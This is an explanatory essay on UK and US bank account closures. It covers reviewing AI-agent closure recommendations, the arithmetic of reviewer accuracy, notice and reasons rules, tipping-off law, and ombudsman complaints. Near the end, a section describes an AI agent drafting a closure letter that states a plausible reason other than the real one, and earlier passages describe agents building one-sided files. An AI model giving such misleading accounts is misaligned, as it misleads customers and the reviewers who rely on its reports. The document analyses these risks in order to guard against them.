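These measures cost money to run, and a determined criminal may adapt to them. They can also harm the customer. A customer who cannot use most of an account for six months is in much the same position as one whose account has been closed, except that they were given no notice. A restriction therefore needs an end date and a named person to review it.

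Another possibility is a basic bank account. When a designated bank ends a payment account, the FCA expects it to consider whether the customer now qualifies for one. Staff do not always do this well. A third of the experiences in a mystery shopping exercise were poor or very poor, according to the FCA's *Banks told to improve access to basic accounts*. Regulation Tomorrow's *FCA publishes examples of good and poor practice* (2026) reports that eligible customers often had to raise the subject themselves. But a UK basic account can still send and receive transfers, so by itself it does little to stop a money mule.

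Singapore has gone further with limited-purpose accounts, which FATF says are for higher-risk people, including those who have committed serious financial crimes. Banks monitor the accounts closely, document each risk assessment and must offer a clear process for reviewing a closure. The EBA's practical argument for keeping such people in the banking system is that customers whom banks reject may turn to channels with less monitoring.

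### Weigh vulnerability and harm

The reviewer should find out whether this is the customer's only account, whether wages or benefits go into it, and who else depends on the money. Illness, disability or a recent bereavement may explain a late reply. The FCA suggests giving these customers more time before closure, passing the case to a specialist team, or helping them switch banks. Staff must not assume that a person with a learning disability is unable to run an account.

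The Information Commissioner's Office recognises in its draft guidance on automated decisions that freezing an account may affect some people far more than others. A bank can rarely tell who these people are, because it rarely knows who has savings elsewhere. Inside Privacy's *UK ICO consults on draft automated decision making guidance* explains that the regulator encourages organisations to apply the legal safeguards to everyone unless they can confidently identify those who would be more affected.

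A vulnerable customer can still pose a financial crime risk, because criminals recruit vulnerable people as money mules. Leaving the account open may expose the customer to more pressure and create more victims. In such a case, the bank may need to block payments at once but give the customer more time and help to find another account.

The Consumer Duty covers individuals, very small businesses and charities with a turnover below £1 million. It does not cover larger charities, although wrongly closing a larger charity's account may hurt far more people.

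### Decide and record the reasons

The reviewer now chooses between keeping the account, restricting it and ending the relationship. The record should contain:

- the facts, with a link to the source of each;
- the statement of risk;
- the customer's explanation and why the reviewer accepted or rejected it;
- the lesser measures considered and why they would or would not work;
- any vulnerability, and what the bank did about it;
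- the decision, the date and the reviewer's name.

The reviewer should write down the reasons for the decision when making it, and the record should make sense without mentioning any suspicious activity report. A complaint handler who has never seen the case should be able to follow the reasoning from the evidence to the decision. The EBA points out that such a record also helps the bank defend itself against a claim.

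A decision to keep the customer needs as full a record as a decision to close the account. Without one, the next alert will restart the whole inquiry. The record also protects a reviewer who reasonably decided to keep a customer who later turns out to be a criminal. Reviewers without that protection will tend to close accounts.

### When to involve a second person or a committee

| Who decides | Suitable cases | For | Against |
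|---|---|---|---|
| One trained reviewer | Clear evidence, little harm, or a decision to keep the account | Fast, with one person responsible | Nobody catches that person's mistakes |
| Two reviewers | The customer's only account, a vulnerable customer, disputed facts, or relatives' accounts | A fresh reading of the evidence | Slower, and worth little if the second person reads only the first one's conclusion |
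| A committee | Politicians, reputation risk, large charities, or a policy that affects a whole category | A wider range of knowledge and enough authority to change the policy | Slow and expensive, and members may defer to the paper or to each other |

After the Coutts affair, Travers Smith recommended an extra check that the stated reason for closing an account matches the facts. A second reviewer can do this check.

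If a bank requires a second signature for only one outcome, it should be the exit, because a bank that keeps an account can keep monitoring it and close it later. Requiring a second signature only when a reviewer disagrees with the AI agent makes agreement the easier choice in every case.

A senior manager who signed the statement the FCA requested about customers' lawful views has a personal interest in knowing how reviewers reach their decisions, even though the FCA does not require a senior manager to approve each closure.

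### How the reviewer's accuracy changes the result

Suppose, with invented figures, that a bank has 1,000,000 customers and 1,000 of them are criminals. Its system flags 90% of the criminals and 1% of everyone else. It therefore flags 900 criminals and 9,990 innocent customers, so about 92% of the 10,890 flagged customers are innocent, even though the system is right about 99% of innocent customers.

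A reviewer then examines every flag, clears 90% of the 9,990 innocent customers and upholds the flag on 90% of the 900 criminals. This leaves 999 wrongful exits and 810 correct ones, so more than half of the people who lose their accounts have done nothing wrong.

| Review of the 10,890 flags | Wrongful exits | Correct exits | Share of exits that are wrongful |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 9,990 | 900 | 92% |
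| Clears half of the innocent | 4,995 | 810 | 86% |
| Clears 90% of the innocent | 999 | 810 | 55% |
| Clears 99% of the innocent | 100 | 810 | 11% |

The reviewer who clears only half of the innocent customers makes five times as many wrongful exits as the one who clears 90% of them, and catches no more criminals.

A second reviewer can prevent many wrongful exits. If another person of the same ability examines the 1,809 proposed exits and makes independent mistakes, about 100 wrongful exits and 729 correct ones remain. The improvement would be much smaller if both reviewers read the same misleading summary, because their mistakes would not be independent.

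The share of exits that are wrongful depends heavily on what proportion of the flagged customers are criminals. If earlier investigation has removed most false alarms, and half of the remaining customers are criminals, only one in ten exits will be wrongful when the reviewer is right 90% of the time. A bank cannot judge its reviewers' decisions without some idea of this proportion.

### The cost of a thorough review

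Mass-market accounts earn little, so banks can reasonably object that they cannot give each one an hour of an investigator's time. In the example, suppose an hour of review costs £40, the careful reviewer takes an hour per file, and the hurried reviewer, who clears half of the innocent customers, takes ten minutes. Careful review then takes 10,890 hours and costs £435,600, while hurried review takes 1,815 hours and costs £72,600.

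The extra £363,000 prevents 3,996 wrongful exits, at about £91 each. An account that brings in £100 a year after monitoring costs would cover that within a year, before counting any complaints or redress. Careful review costs about 44p per customer across the whole customer base, because the bank reviews only the 1.1% its system flags.

Real figures make the objection look even weaker, but not baseless. UK banks and building societies ended 473,556 relationships for financial crime reasons in 2024/25 and had the equivalent of 20,009 full-time staff in financial crime roles, according to figures the FCA released under freedom of information law. That is about 24 exits per full-time equivalent, almost the same as in 2019/20, because staff numbers have grown nearly as fast as exits. One more hour on every exit would take about 287 people working 1,650 hours a year, or 1.4% of those staff.

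This understates the cost, because reviewers must also examine the customers the bank ends up keeping. If banks reviewed six recommendations for every exit, as in the example, the extra hour would take about 1,700 people, or nearly 9% of the staff. That would be expensive but possible, since banks already examine suspicions on this scale. Their nominated officers received 1,684,712 internal reports that year, and banks sent 620,872 reports to the National Crime Agency. The gap suggests that people turn down many suspicions, though it isn't an exact rejection rate because one report to the agency may combine several internal ones.

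Stopping a payment and ending a customer relationship are separate decisions. Banks have good reason to block stolen money immediately, because it can leave an account in minutes, before anyone can interview the customer. They can then review the exit over the following days, as long as they do not leave the customer waiting. The FCA expects a bank that freezes an account to investigate within a reasonable time.

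Not every file needs an hour. Ten minutes may be enough if the statements show stolen money leaving the account as soon as it arrives and the customer admits to having sold access to the account.

### One customer's file

Grace Mensah is a fictional 67-year-old retired hospital cleaner. An AI agent recommends that her bank close her account because it suspects she is a money mule. According to its summary, she is unemployed, received £26,400 in a year from 11 apparently unconnected people and paid out the same amount, usually within a day. One payment went to Ghana. The summary also cites a news article about a Grace Mensah who was convicted of fraud.

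The reviewer first checks Mensah's passport. The woman in the article is 34 and Mensah is not, so the reviewer removes the article from the file. The description "unemployed" comes from a form that Mensah completed 13 years ago, and her statements now show a pension. The agent's totals are correct. But the statements also show that each of the 11 people pays her exactly £200 a month. In 11 of the 12 months she sends £2,400 to one person, a different one each time, and in the other month she keeps the money. Ten of the 11 recipients also pay her.

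The reviewer writes down the risk: "The customer may be moving criminal money for 11 people, who sent her £26,400 in 12 months." The regular amounts suggest an innocent explanation, a rotating savings club, in which members pay into a common pot every month and take turns to receive it. If the club had 12 members paying £200 each, Mensah would receive £2,200 a month from the others, or £26,400 a year. She would pay out the £2,400 pot to another member in each of 11 months, which also comes to £26,400.

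Mensah has not answered the bank's two online messages. The reviewer phones her and learns that her husband, who handled their online banking, died in January. At a branch appointment, she explains the club and brings a notebook listing the members and their turns. Ten of the 11 payouts match the notebook. The August payment went to someone in Ghana who is not on the list, and Mensah says a member asked her to send it to his brother for building work.

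The notebook alone would not settle the case, because anyone could have written it. But three of the members also bank there, and their accounts show that their contributions come from hospital wages. Once the reviewer sets aside the link to Ghana, the remaining concern is a single payment to a person the bank cannot identify. That justifies asking the member about the payment and perhaps requesting a builder's invoice, but it does not justify an exit.

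The reviewer keeps the account open, corrects Mensah's occupation and records the club as the reason for the payments. For the next six months, payouts may go only to members' own UK accounts unless she first provides documents. If the bank's terms forbid using a personal account for other people's money, the bank should treat her use of the account as a question about those terms rather than evidence of crime, and it can help the club open its own account.

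If two of the payers had reported a fraud, or the money had gone to strangers each month, the club would have looked like a cover story. The reviewer would then have blocked further payments and, because this is the customer's only account, asked a colleague to examine the evidence before recommending an exit. In the actual case, a reviewer with only ten minutes would probably have checked the agent's totals, found them correct and closed the account.

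### How to tell whether the review is real

In GB News' *Debanking skyrockets to record high as nearly 500,000 accounts shut down*, UK Finance, the banks' trade body, says that banks close accounts "only after extensive review and investigation". James Graham of the Prosperity Institute, a think tank, replies that nobody believes all these customers are financial criminals. Closures at the retail and wholesale banks in the FCA's figures rose tenfold, from 45,091 in 2016/17 to 453,230 in 2024/25, but this doesn't show who is right, because the rise could reflect more crime, better detection or less careful decisions.

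A bank's own logs are more informative. Several patterns suggest that staff are only approving what the software recommends:

- Reviewers approve files faster than anyone could read the statements, or never open them.
- The recorded reasons repeat the agent's wording.
- Reviewers hardly ever question a customer or choose a lesser measure.
- They reject recommendations only for clerical errors.
- Agreeing takes one click, while disagreeing requires a form and a manager's approval.
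- Managers set targets for completed files but never check the decisions.

The FCA's *Outcomes monitoring* (2026) criticises firms that rely on completed reviews instead of evidence about customers' outcomes. It praises a firm that individually examined each customer above a risk threshold, then closed some accounts, reviewed others further and checked on some customers' welfare.

Averages can hide poor reviews in one group of cases. The ICO's *Meaningful human involvement* describes recruitment in which a manager carefully weighs the successful candidates but rejects others with a click because of a low automated score. A bank's reviewers may similarly read business customers' files closely but rush through those of personal customers, so the bank should check the two sets of reviews separately.

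A quick approval may mean only that the case was clear, so a bank also needs to test reviewers' decisions directly. In a blind second review, another investigator receives the source records without the agent's recommendation or the first reviewer's decision. If the two reviewers disagree, a senior investigator works out why. The sample should include customers the first reviewer decided to keep, or the test will find wrongful exits but miss overlooked crime.

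A bank can also test reviewers by placing files with known errors in their queue. The ICO's *Human review*, a guide to auditing AI systems, suggests "mystery shopping" with deliberately misleading information, along with manageable caseloads and a log of every decision a reviewer overrides. One file might include another person's conviction, and another might leave out the customer's explanation. Some files should contain sound recommendations, so a reviewer cannot pass by rejecting everything. The bank must use fictional customers or make sure no decision in the test affects a real account.

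Even a small test can distinguish reviewers who catch most wrong recommendations from those who miss many. Out of 20 wrong recommendations of equal difficulty, a reviewer who detects 90% would catch 18 on average, while one who detects half would catch 18 or more only about once in 5,000 tests. Reviewers should know that such tests happen, but not which files are in them.

Finally, the bank should track how often it reverses an exit after a complaint, and trace each reversal to the reviewer and to the agent's original mistake. The reversal rate can be low even when many exits were wrong. In the earlier example, if 5% of the 999 wrongly exited customers complained and half of those succeeded, the bank would reverse about 25 of its 1,809 exits. It could report that 98.6% of its exits were not reversed, even though more than half of all the exits were wrong.

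## Telling the customer: notice, reasons and secrecy

After a reviewer decides to close an account, the bank has to tell the customer. Until April 2026, UK law did not generally require the bank to say why. For contracts made since then, the bank must normally explain its reasons, tell the customer how to complain and give 90 days' notice instead of two months. But the new rules contain broad exceptions for suspected crime, and secrecy laws restrict what a bank can reveal about its reports to the authorities, so a customer can lose an account without learning what the bank suspected.

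### How the UK reform came about

The reform predates the Coutts affair. In 2022 PayPal temporarily suspended several accounts, including those of the campaign group the Free Speech Union, and the government promised to review the rules on closing payment accounts. Its call for evidence drew more than 60 responses, about half of which dealt with closures. HM Treasury, the finance ministry, summarised them in *Payment account contract termination and freedom of expression*, a policy statement published in July 2023. Financial firms generally thought the existing rules worked, and several warned that new limits could make it harder to comply with financial crime law. Consumer groups said that customers sometimes received little explanation, and that unclear regulations allowed contracts to set shorter notice periods.

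The responses did not establish whether firms were closing accounts for political reasons. The government decided to improve the process for all customers. It promised 90 days' notice and a "clear and tailored" reason unless giving the reason would be unlawful.

HM Treasury's *Payment service contract termination rule changes* (October 2023) describes what would count as a reason. A bank that closes an account because it does not want the cost or reputational risk of a category of customer should say so. It may use standard reason codes if they are specific enough. It is not enough to tell customers that they have breached the "Acceptable Use Policy" without saying which part and why.

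HM Treasury then published a near-final draft in March 2024, with a policy note titled *The Payment Services (Contract Terminations Amendment) Regulations 2024* (2024). The draft let a bank withhold notice and reasons if it reasonably believed that someone was using the account in connection with serious crime. Financial firms objected that this threshold was too hard to meet. The final version requires only "reasonable grounds to suspect", a change HM Treasury explains in its *Explanatory Memorandum* (2025). A single fraud report from another bank, for example, might justify suspicion but not belief.

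The duties to give notice and reasons look likely to last. In HM Treasury's *Modernising Payment Services Regulation* (July 2026), the government proposed moving many payment rules from legislation to the FCA's rulebook, but committed to keeping these duties in legislation.

### What a closure notice must contain

HM Treasury's *The Payment Services and Payment Accounts (Contract Termination) (Amendment) Regulations 2025* added regulations 51A to 51D to the Payment Services Regulations 2017. Under regulation 51B, a bank that wants to end an open-ended contract made on or after 28 April 2026 must give the customer at least 90 days' notice. The notice must include an explanation "sufficiently detailed and specific" for the customer to understand why the contract is ending. It must also set out how to complain to the bank and any right to go to the Financial Ombudsman Service.

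The rules contain no exception for credit risk or reputation risk, as DLA Piper pointed out. Coutts did not give its reasons in its letters to Farage, but a bank closing an account in a similar case under a new contract would have to.

Larger businesses have less protection. A bank can agree with a business customer that the rules will not apply, unless the customer is a micro-enterprise or a charity. HM Treasury still expects banks to give larger businesses 90 days' notice and clear reasons as standard practice. The rules also do not cover payment contracts that are consumer credit agreements, according to Norton Rose Fulbright's *New termination provisions for PSR contracts*.

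The contract continues during the 90-day notice period, but the customer is not guaranteed use of the account. A bank with grounds to block a card or a payment can still do so, and a customer whose money the bank has frozen gains little from the account staying open.

### The exceptions

| Situation | Notice | Reasons required? |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary exit, including one over cost, reputation or general risk | 90 days | Yes |
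| The bank cannot complete customer due diligence | None | No |
| Immigration law requires the closure | None | No |
| The bank has reasonable grounds to suspect a link between the payment service and serious crime | None | No |
| The FCA, the Treasury or a Secretary of State requires the closure | None | No |
| The bank reasonably believes that a customer's dealings with a third party involve, or are likely to involve, an offence, and that the customer used the payment service in connection with them | None | No |
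| The bank considers that the customer committed a listed harassment or public order offence against its staff | Without delay, with no minimum period | Yes |
| The customer gave incorrect information, and the bank would otherwise have refused the contract | Without delay, with no minimum period | Yes |
| Another legal duty conflicts with the rules | As much as that duty allows | As far as that duty allows |

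Where the table shows no notice, the bank does not have to tell the customer how to complain either.

The exception for incomplete due diligence is broader than its justification. The bank has to stop transactions, so it cannot give the customer 90 days' notice, but that duty does not justify letting it withhold its reasons. Telling a customer that the bank still needs proof of address reveals no suspicion and might prompt them to supply it.

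The conflict rule requires more judgement from the bank. For example, a full explanation might lead a customer to attack staff, whom the bank has a duty to protect under health and safety law. The bank must then decide how much notice and information it can still safely give, and provide that much.

### What remains for a customer suspected of crime

The serious crime exception covers much of a financial crime team's work. It relies on a list of offences in the Serious Crime Act 2007, which includes money laundering and fraud. The bank only has to suspect a link between the crime and the payment service, not that the customer knew about the crime. A student tricked into passing on stolen money could therefore lose an account without notice or reasons. The exception also covers past use of the payment service, however long ago.

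This is a weaker protection than the government promised in July 2023, when it said banks would have to give reasons unless doing so was unlawful. The final exception lets a bank withhold reasons that it could lawfully give. The rules for basic bank accounts are closer to that promise. Under new contracts for these accounts, when a bank tells a customer its grounds for closure, it must explain them in detail unless that would be unlawful.

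The exception applies only if the bank has reasonable grounds that concern the payment services it provides under that contract. A high risk score that comes mainly from a customer's occupation does not qualify, because it is not evidence of how anyone used the account. General unease about charities that work abroad and the cost of enhanced due diligence do not qualify either. A bank that closes an account for one of those reasons must give the customer 90 days' notice and an explanation, even if its financial crime team made the decision.

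However, the bank decides which exception applies, and the customer cannot see the file. By classifying a closure as suspected crime, the bank avoids monitoring the account for three more months and writing a detailed letter. The reviewer should therefore record the grounds for using the exception separately from the grounds for closing the account.

When the exception applies, regulation 51C removes only the duty to give notice. It does not stop a bank from giving notice or reasons voluntarily. The Consumer Duty still applies, and the customer can still complain, whether or not the bank tells them so.

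### Two customers, one closing date

Suppose a bank decides on 1 December 2026 to close two personal current accounts and writes to both customers that day. Amy opened her account in 2019, and Ben opened his in May 2026. Neither contract promises more than the law requires.

| Reason for closure | Amy, 2019 contract | Ben, May 2026 contract |
|---|---|---|
| The account costs too much to monitor | Two months, to 1 February 2027; no duty to give reasons | 90 days, to 1 March 2027; reasons and complaint information |
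| The bank cannot complete its identity checks | The bank must end the relationship; no duty to give reasons | The bank must end the relationship; no duty to give notice or reasons |
| Suspected fraud through the account | Two months, unless contract law or another legal duty permits less; no duty to give reasons | No duty to give notice or reasons |
| Criminal harassment of staff | Two months, unless contract law or another legal duty permits less; no duty to give reasons | Immediate closure possible, but with reasons and complaint information |

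If the reason is commercial, Ben is better off because he gets four more weeks' notice and an explanation. If the bank suspects fraud, Amy has more protection in principle, because regulation 51A, which governs older contracts, does not list serious crime as an exception. To close her account at once, the bank has to rely on another legal duty or on general contract law, for instance because she has seriously broken the agreement. In practice this may not help her much, since someone who commits fraud through an account has usually broken its terms. HM Treasury acknowledged that ambiguities in the old rules had led banks to give inconsistent notice.

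The government did not apply the new rules to existing contracts, so long-standing customers like Amy will not get the statutory right to reasons unless they enter into a new contract. But their banks can offer them the same terms voluntarily.

### What banks have done since April 2026

NatWest told its existing current account customers in *Changes to your terms* (2026) that from 1 October 2026 it would give at least 90 days' notice and explain why it was closing an account, except in some limited situations. If Amy banked with NatWest, she would therefore have much the same rights under her contract as Ben has under the regulations.

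Ulster Bank announced a similar change for business customers in *Your Business account terms and other services*, but kept the right to close some accounts immediately without giving a reason. Bank of Ireland UK was more cautious, promising 90 days' notice only "in some cases" in its *Notice of changes to our personal current account terms and conditions*. Secure Trust Bank issued separate terms, *Personal Savings Account Terms & Conditions* (2026), for accounts opened from 28 April 2026. The FCA revised its guidance in May to match the new rules, according to A&O Shearman's *UK FCA updates payments and e-money approach document* (2026).

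These documents show what banks promise. To find out how banks use the exceptions, a researcher would have to compare closure letters with the banks' files on those closures. Public disputes usually include only the customer's account.

One such dispute began in June 2026, when Lloyds Banking Group closed the account of The Canary, a left-wing news website that had been a customer for nearly a decade. The Canary said Lloyds was withholding a substantial amount of its money, and linked the closure to banks' treatment of pro-Palestinian organisations, according to Morning Star's *The Canary debanked by Lloyds*. It also complained that it had received no explanation, according to the Chinese-language newspaper 星島日報's *英國左翼媒體《金絲雀》遭勞埃德銀行集團無預警關閉帳戶，資金遭扣押* (2026). Lloyds said only that it does not comment on individual customers, according to the socialist blog post *R.I.P. The Canary?* (Chapel,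 2026). The Canary shut down in October and blamed the account closure and a dispute with former staff.

None of this shows why Lloyds acted. But if the contract was as old as the account, the new duty to give reasons did not apply, so Lloyds could have withheld them even if they were purely commercial.

### Tipping off and the secrecy of reports

Banks also have a legal reason for silence. Under section 333A of the Proceeds of Crime Act 2002, people who work in banks and other regulated businesses can commit the offence of tipping off if they disclose that someone has reported a suspicion of money laundering, or that an investigation is under way or being considered. It is an offence only if the disclosure is likely to prejudice an investigation and the information came to them through their work. The maximum sentence is two years in prison.

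Asking a customer about a suspicious payment does not by itself disclose a report or an investigation. But a detailed letter sent soon after a report may let the customer work out that one was made. Employees have good reason to say nothing, because they can be prosecuted for saying too much but not for withholding an explanation. HM Treasury referred banks to guidance from the Joint Money Laundering Steering Group, an industry body, on closing accounts and handling complaints in these cases.

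Giving no reason can also reveal a bank's suspicion. If the bank explains its ordinary account closures, a customer whose account is suddenly closed without explanation can guess that the bank suspects a crime. The bank reveals less about whom it has reported if it gives factual explanations both to customers it has reported and to those it has not.

In the United States, the Bank Secrecy Act prohibits a bank from disclosing a SAR or any information that would reveal that one exists. The prohibition applies even if disclosure is unlikely to harm a particular investigation, so in that respect it is stricter than the UK offence. But under the US rules, the facts, transactions and documents behind a SAR are not confidential.

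### The US joint statement of September 2026

In June 2025, US regulators asked for ideas on reducing payment fraud. Some respondents asked what a bank could tell a customer when it might file a suspicious activity report (SAR) or close the account. The US Treasury's FinCEN and four federal regulators of banks and credit unions answered on 2 September 2026 in the *Joint Statement on Suspicious Activity Report Confidentiality Considerations Regarding Communications with Customers* (2026).

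The agencies confirmed that a bank may discuss the dates, amounts and parties of suspicious transactions with a customer. It may ask where money came from or what a payment was for, and warn the customer about money mule schemes. It may also say that a closure could relate to suspected fraud or other suspicious activity. It must not reveal to the customer that a SAR exists.

The agencies also said that disclosing the facts alone does not count as revealing a SAR, even if a customer who knows how banks work might deduce from them that the bank has filed one. This gives staff a clearer boundary than the UK offence, under which they have to judge whether their words are likely to harm an investigation. The agencies still advised banks to take care and consider each case individually.

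The statement did not change any legal requirement or set new supervisory expectations. A US bank can no longer plausibly claim that SAR confidentiality prevents it from talking to a customer about their payments, but it may still refuse to do so.

### Whether banks should have to explain

A customer who knows why the bank acted can correct a mistake. The fictional Grace Mensah kept her account because the reviewer asked about particular payments. If the bank had sent her a standard closure letter, she would not have known that her savings club notebook mattered. A duty to give reasons may also improve the decision, because a reviewer who has to explain a closure to the customer needs a reason that will hold if the customer disputes it.

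Criminals also receive closure letters, and an explanation can help them avoid detection. A launderer who learns that the bank noticed money leaving within an hour can wait a day next time. A gang can learn something from the closures alone by comparing the accounts it lost with those it kept. But if each lost account combined large transfers, quick withdrawals and new payees, the gang would need an explanation to know which of these to change, and a gang with many accounts could collect many explanations.

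This is a good argument for keeping detection methods secret, but a weaker one for refusing to discuss customers' own payments, which they already know about, especially if the bank has asked about them. A bank could also explain its decision once an investigation ends, although an explanation six months late does little to help someone who needed the account to pay rent.

Some banks fear that a legal duty would limit their freedom to manage risk. HM Treasury estimated that the reform would cost providers £76.1 million over ten years, and put no monetary value on the benefits to customers. The annual cost is about £7.6 million, or £16 for each financial crime exit at UK banks and building societies in 2024/25. Counting closures for other reasons would lower the cost per closure. The estimate covers learning the rules and updating policies and systems, but writing individual explanations year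 after year could cost considerably more.

A fairer rule than the UK's general exception for suspected serious crime would require banks to disclose the disputed facts unless this would be unlawful or likely to harm an investigation. Such a rule would also be close to the government's original promise. The main difficulty is that a bank often does not know whether the police are investigating, and employees who guess wrong risk prosecution. The current exception gives them certainty, but it harms innocent customers who could have answered a simple question.

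### Three explanations of one closure

Helen Marsh is a fictional sole trader who sells second-hand phones and opened a bank account in May 2026. In June she received three transfers totalling £6,150 and withdrew £5,900 in cash within two days. When the bank asked about the transfers, she said they were for phones and sent a sales record for one of them, worth £1,800. The bank reported its suspicion to the National Crime Agency in July, and on 1 December it decided to close her account.

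The bank could probably rely on the serious crime exception, but it would prefer to explain. Its nominated officer concludes that repeating facts the bank has already discussed with Marsh is unlikely to harm an investigation. The first draft is an empty formula:

> Following a review, we have decided that your account is outside our risk appetite. We are unable to discuss this decision further.

Marsh learns nothing that she could check or answer. If regulation 51B applied, this letter would not satisfy it. A lawful and useful letter would be more specific:

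> We will close your account on 1 March 2027. Between 8 and 10 June you received three transfers totalling £6,150, and by 12 June you had withdrawn £5,900 in cash. You told us the transfers were for phones. The sales record you sent covers £1,800, and we still do not know what the other £4,350 was for. If you have records of those sales, or if we have any of these facts wrong, please reply by 15 January. Someone who did not make this decision will then look at your case again. You can also complain to us and, if you are unhappy with our answer, to the Financial Ombudsman Service.

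From this letter, Marsh learns the facts, what evidence is missing and how to provide it. The letter doesn't mention the report or how the bank noticed the payments. A US bank could add that the closure may relate to suspected fraud, but a UK bank would first have to consider whether saying so might harm an investigation. If the bank had never asked Marsh about the June payments, even this letter might reveal too much.

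The third draft discloses information that the bank should keep to itself:

> Our system flagged your account because more than 90% of the money you received left as cash within 48 hours. We reported you to the National Crime Agency on 20 July, and the police are investigating one of the people who paid you.

Mentioning the report and the investigation could amount to tipping off. The percentage and the time limit would help a launderer avoid the next alert, and the last clause reveals confidential information about somebody else. None of these details would help Marsh prove that she sold the phones.

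### When an AI agent writes the reasons

An AI agent can turn a case file into a polite, detailed letter in seconds, so a bank can explain each closure individually with much less work. But the letter may not give the real grounds for the closure. Suppose the reviewer closed Marsh's account because of a high risk score and never looked at her sales record. An agent that drafts the letter from the whole file may present the unexplained £4,350 as the reason. That explanation would be false even if every fact in the letter were correct, and Marsh would waste time looking for records that could not save her account.

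Regulation 51B requires an explanation of "the reasons for termination", so a plausible reason that the agent found afterwards does not satisfy it. Secrecy makes this error more likely, since an agent that can't mention a SAR may choose whichever other ground sounds most acceptable, such as an unanswered message or the cost of the account. Reason codes carry a similar risk, because an agent can expand a two-word code into a paragraph of details that nobody considered when deciding to close the account.

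To prevent this, the reviewer should record the grounds before the agent drafts anything. The agent should then receive only that record and the facts it relies on. Keeping SARs out of the agent's material also makes accidental disclosure less likely.

Before sending the letter, the reviewer should check whether the bank would keep the account if the customer disproved the stated reason. If the bank would close Marsh's account even with complete sales records, the letter should not give missing records as the reason. The bank can later test its letters by looking at customers who supplied everything it asked for in them. If almost all of those customers still lost their accounts, the stated reasons were probably not the real ones.

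## How a customer can challenge a closure

A customer who wants to keep an account has to act quickly, because the notice period often ends before any outside body reaches a decision. In the UK, the customer complains first to the bank and then to the Financial Ombudsman Service. A request for personal data may reveal part of the bank's file, and a court can sometimes order the bank to show more of it. US customers have no ombudsman for bank disputes, but they can complain to the bank or its regulators, or sue.

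### The complaint to the bank

FCA rules require a bank to investigate complaints competently, diligently and impartially, but the bank chooses who investigates and whether that person checks the original records. A complaint handler may read only the case file that an AI agent prepared, see that the closure is consistent with it, and reject the complaint.

A customer can ask for a handler who had no part in the decision and send evidence that the file lacks. For example, if a phone seller sends sales records for £4,350 in unexplained transfers, the handler has to compare the records with the transfers. A letter that only calls the closure unfair gives the handler nothing to check. A customer who received no reasons can still send documents that explain the largest or most unusual recent payments. If software alone made the decision to close an individual's account, that person can also demand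 human intervention under data protection law.

The bank has eight weeks to answer a complaint about a closure and 15 days to answer one about charges or notice, according to *Bank account closures*, the Financial Ombudsman Service's guidance for firms. Complaining to the bank is usually the quickest route when it works, because the bank can reverse its decision at any point.

### The Financial Ombudsman Service

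If the bank rejects the complaint or misses the deadline, the customer can go to the ombudsman, normally within six months of the bank's final response. The service is free for individuals, small businesses and smaller charities. An investigator gives an initial view, and either side can then ask an ombudsman for a final decision. If the customer accepts that decision, it binds the bank, and the customer generally cannot sue over the same complaint.

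The Financial Ombudsman Service's starting point is that a bank may close an account if it does so without discrimination, treats the customer fairly and gives reasonable notice. It looks for factual mistakes, wrong information and departures from the bank's own procedures, and applies the rules in force at the time. In June 2026 it still gave two months as the usual notice period in its guidance and told banks that they need not explain a closure. Neither statement is right for contracts made since 28 April 2026, so customers with these contracts should cite regulation 51B in their complaint.

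An account can close before the ombudsman decides the customer's complaint. Suppose Marsh complains on 1 December, the day the bank writes to her. The bank can take until 26 January to answer, which leaves 34 days before her account closes on 1 March. The ombudsman resolved almost half of its cases within three months in 2025/26, according to the Financial Ombudsman Service's *Financial Ombudsman resolved more than 220,000 cases in the last year*, so Marsh will probably lose the account before she gets a decision, unless the bank agrees to wait. A customer whose account was closed without notice has already lost it when she complains.

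The most detailed complaint figures are for 2023/24, when the ombudsman received 3,858 complaints about closed or frozen accounts, up from 2,683 the year before (Kubiak, 2024, *Debanking complaints soar in wake of Farage fiasco*). That year's complaints included 705 "restricted" cases, which involve financial crime concerns or a politically exposed person, up from 243 in 2020/21. The ombudsman upheld 36% of closure complaints in 2023/24, compared with 27% or less in each of the three previous years. Across all financial products, it upheld 30% of complaints in 2025/26.

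More recent figures do not separate closures from other disputes. International Adviser's *FOS sees slight uptick in complaints in second quarter* reported that current accounts drew 8,900 complaints between April and June 2026, more than any other product, but that fraud and scams were the main cause.

Very few people who lose an account over financial crime complain to the ombudsman. UK banks and building societies ended about 670 relationships for that reason in 2024/25 for every restricted complaint the ombudsman received the year before. Some of those who did not complain were criminals with no wish to do so. Others may not have known that they could, particularly if the bank gave neither reasons nor complaint information. The 36% therefore does not show what share of closures are wrong. It also includes complaints that succeeded only because of short notice or poor communication.

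### What the ombudsman can read and order

FCA rules allow the ombudsman to accept evidence from a bank in confidence and give the customer only a summary or an edited version. This lets someone outside the bank examine a suspicion that the bank may not be allowed to discuss with the customer. But customers cannot correct errors in evidence they have not seen. A customer mistaken for a convicted fraudster of the same name would notice the error at once, but the ombudsman would find it only by checking the identity details.

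Banks usually have to send the ombudsman an explanation of the closure and any evidence that supports it, along with internal policies, the closure letter, account statements and notes of contact with the customer. The supporting evidence will be one-sided if an AI agent's file was one-sided. The statements and contact notes partly correct for this, because the ombudsman can use them to check the agent's totals and find explanations the customer gave earlier. The ombudsman can also ask for more information, so a customer who doubts that anyone read the file can suggest requesting the log of which records the reviewer opened.

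If the closure was wrong or the notice was too short, the ombudsman is likely to tell the bank to repay financial losses, such as fees for missed payments, and may add compensation for distress and inconvenience. It can also order the bank to reopen the account "if appropriate". Most of the guidance on remedies concerns money, and a customer who has already moved to another bank may prefer money to a reopened account.

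In the Financial Ombudsman Service case *DRN 5822472*, a business owner, Mr M, complained about Starling Bank's review and closure of an account, which he said had severely damaged the business's income. He objected to slow replies, the lack of phone calls, short notice and the absence of specific reasons for the review. Starling offered £500 and said it would consider losses between 25 April and 19 June 2025 if he could prove them. Mr M wanted the losses paid, more compensation and the information he had requested. Both the offer and his demands concerned the effects of Starling's conduct. A business making a similar claim needs dated proof of each lost order or failed payment.

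### Asking for the bank's records

Individuals can ask a bank for a copy of the personal data it holds about them. The request is free, and the bank normally has a month to reply, or up to three for a complex request. The request doesn't oblige anyone to reconsider the closure, but the reply can show the customer what to dispute, so it makes sense to send the request with the complaint and to ask specifically for risk scores, alerts, reviewers' notes and any software-generated summaries.

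The amount of material banks give customers varies widely. Coutts gave Nigel Farage 40 pages. NatWest, which belongs to the same group, gave the barrister David Lonsdale four pages in February 2018, according to Kingsley Napley's *Disclosure of Suspicious Activity Reports may not amount to Tipping-off* (2018). This may be largely because Coutts was worried about its reputation, whereas NatWest had reported Lonsdale to the National Crime Agency.

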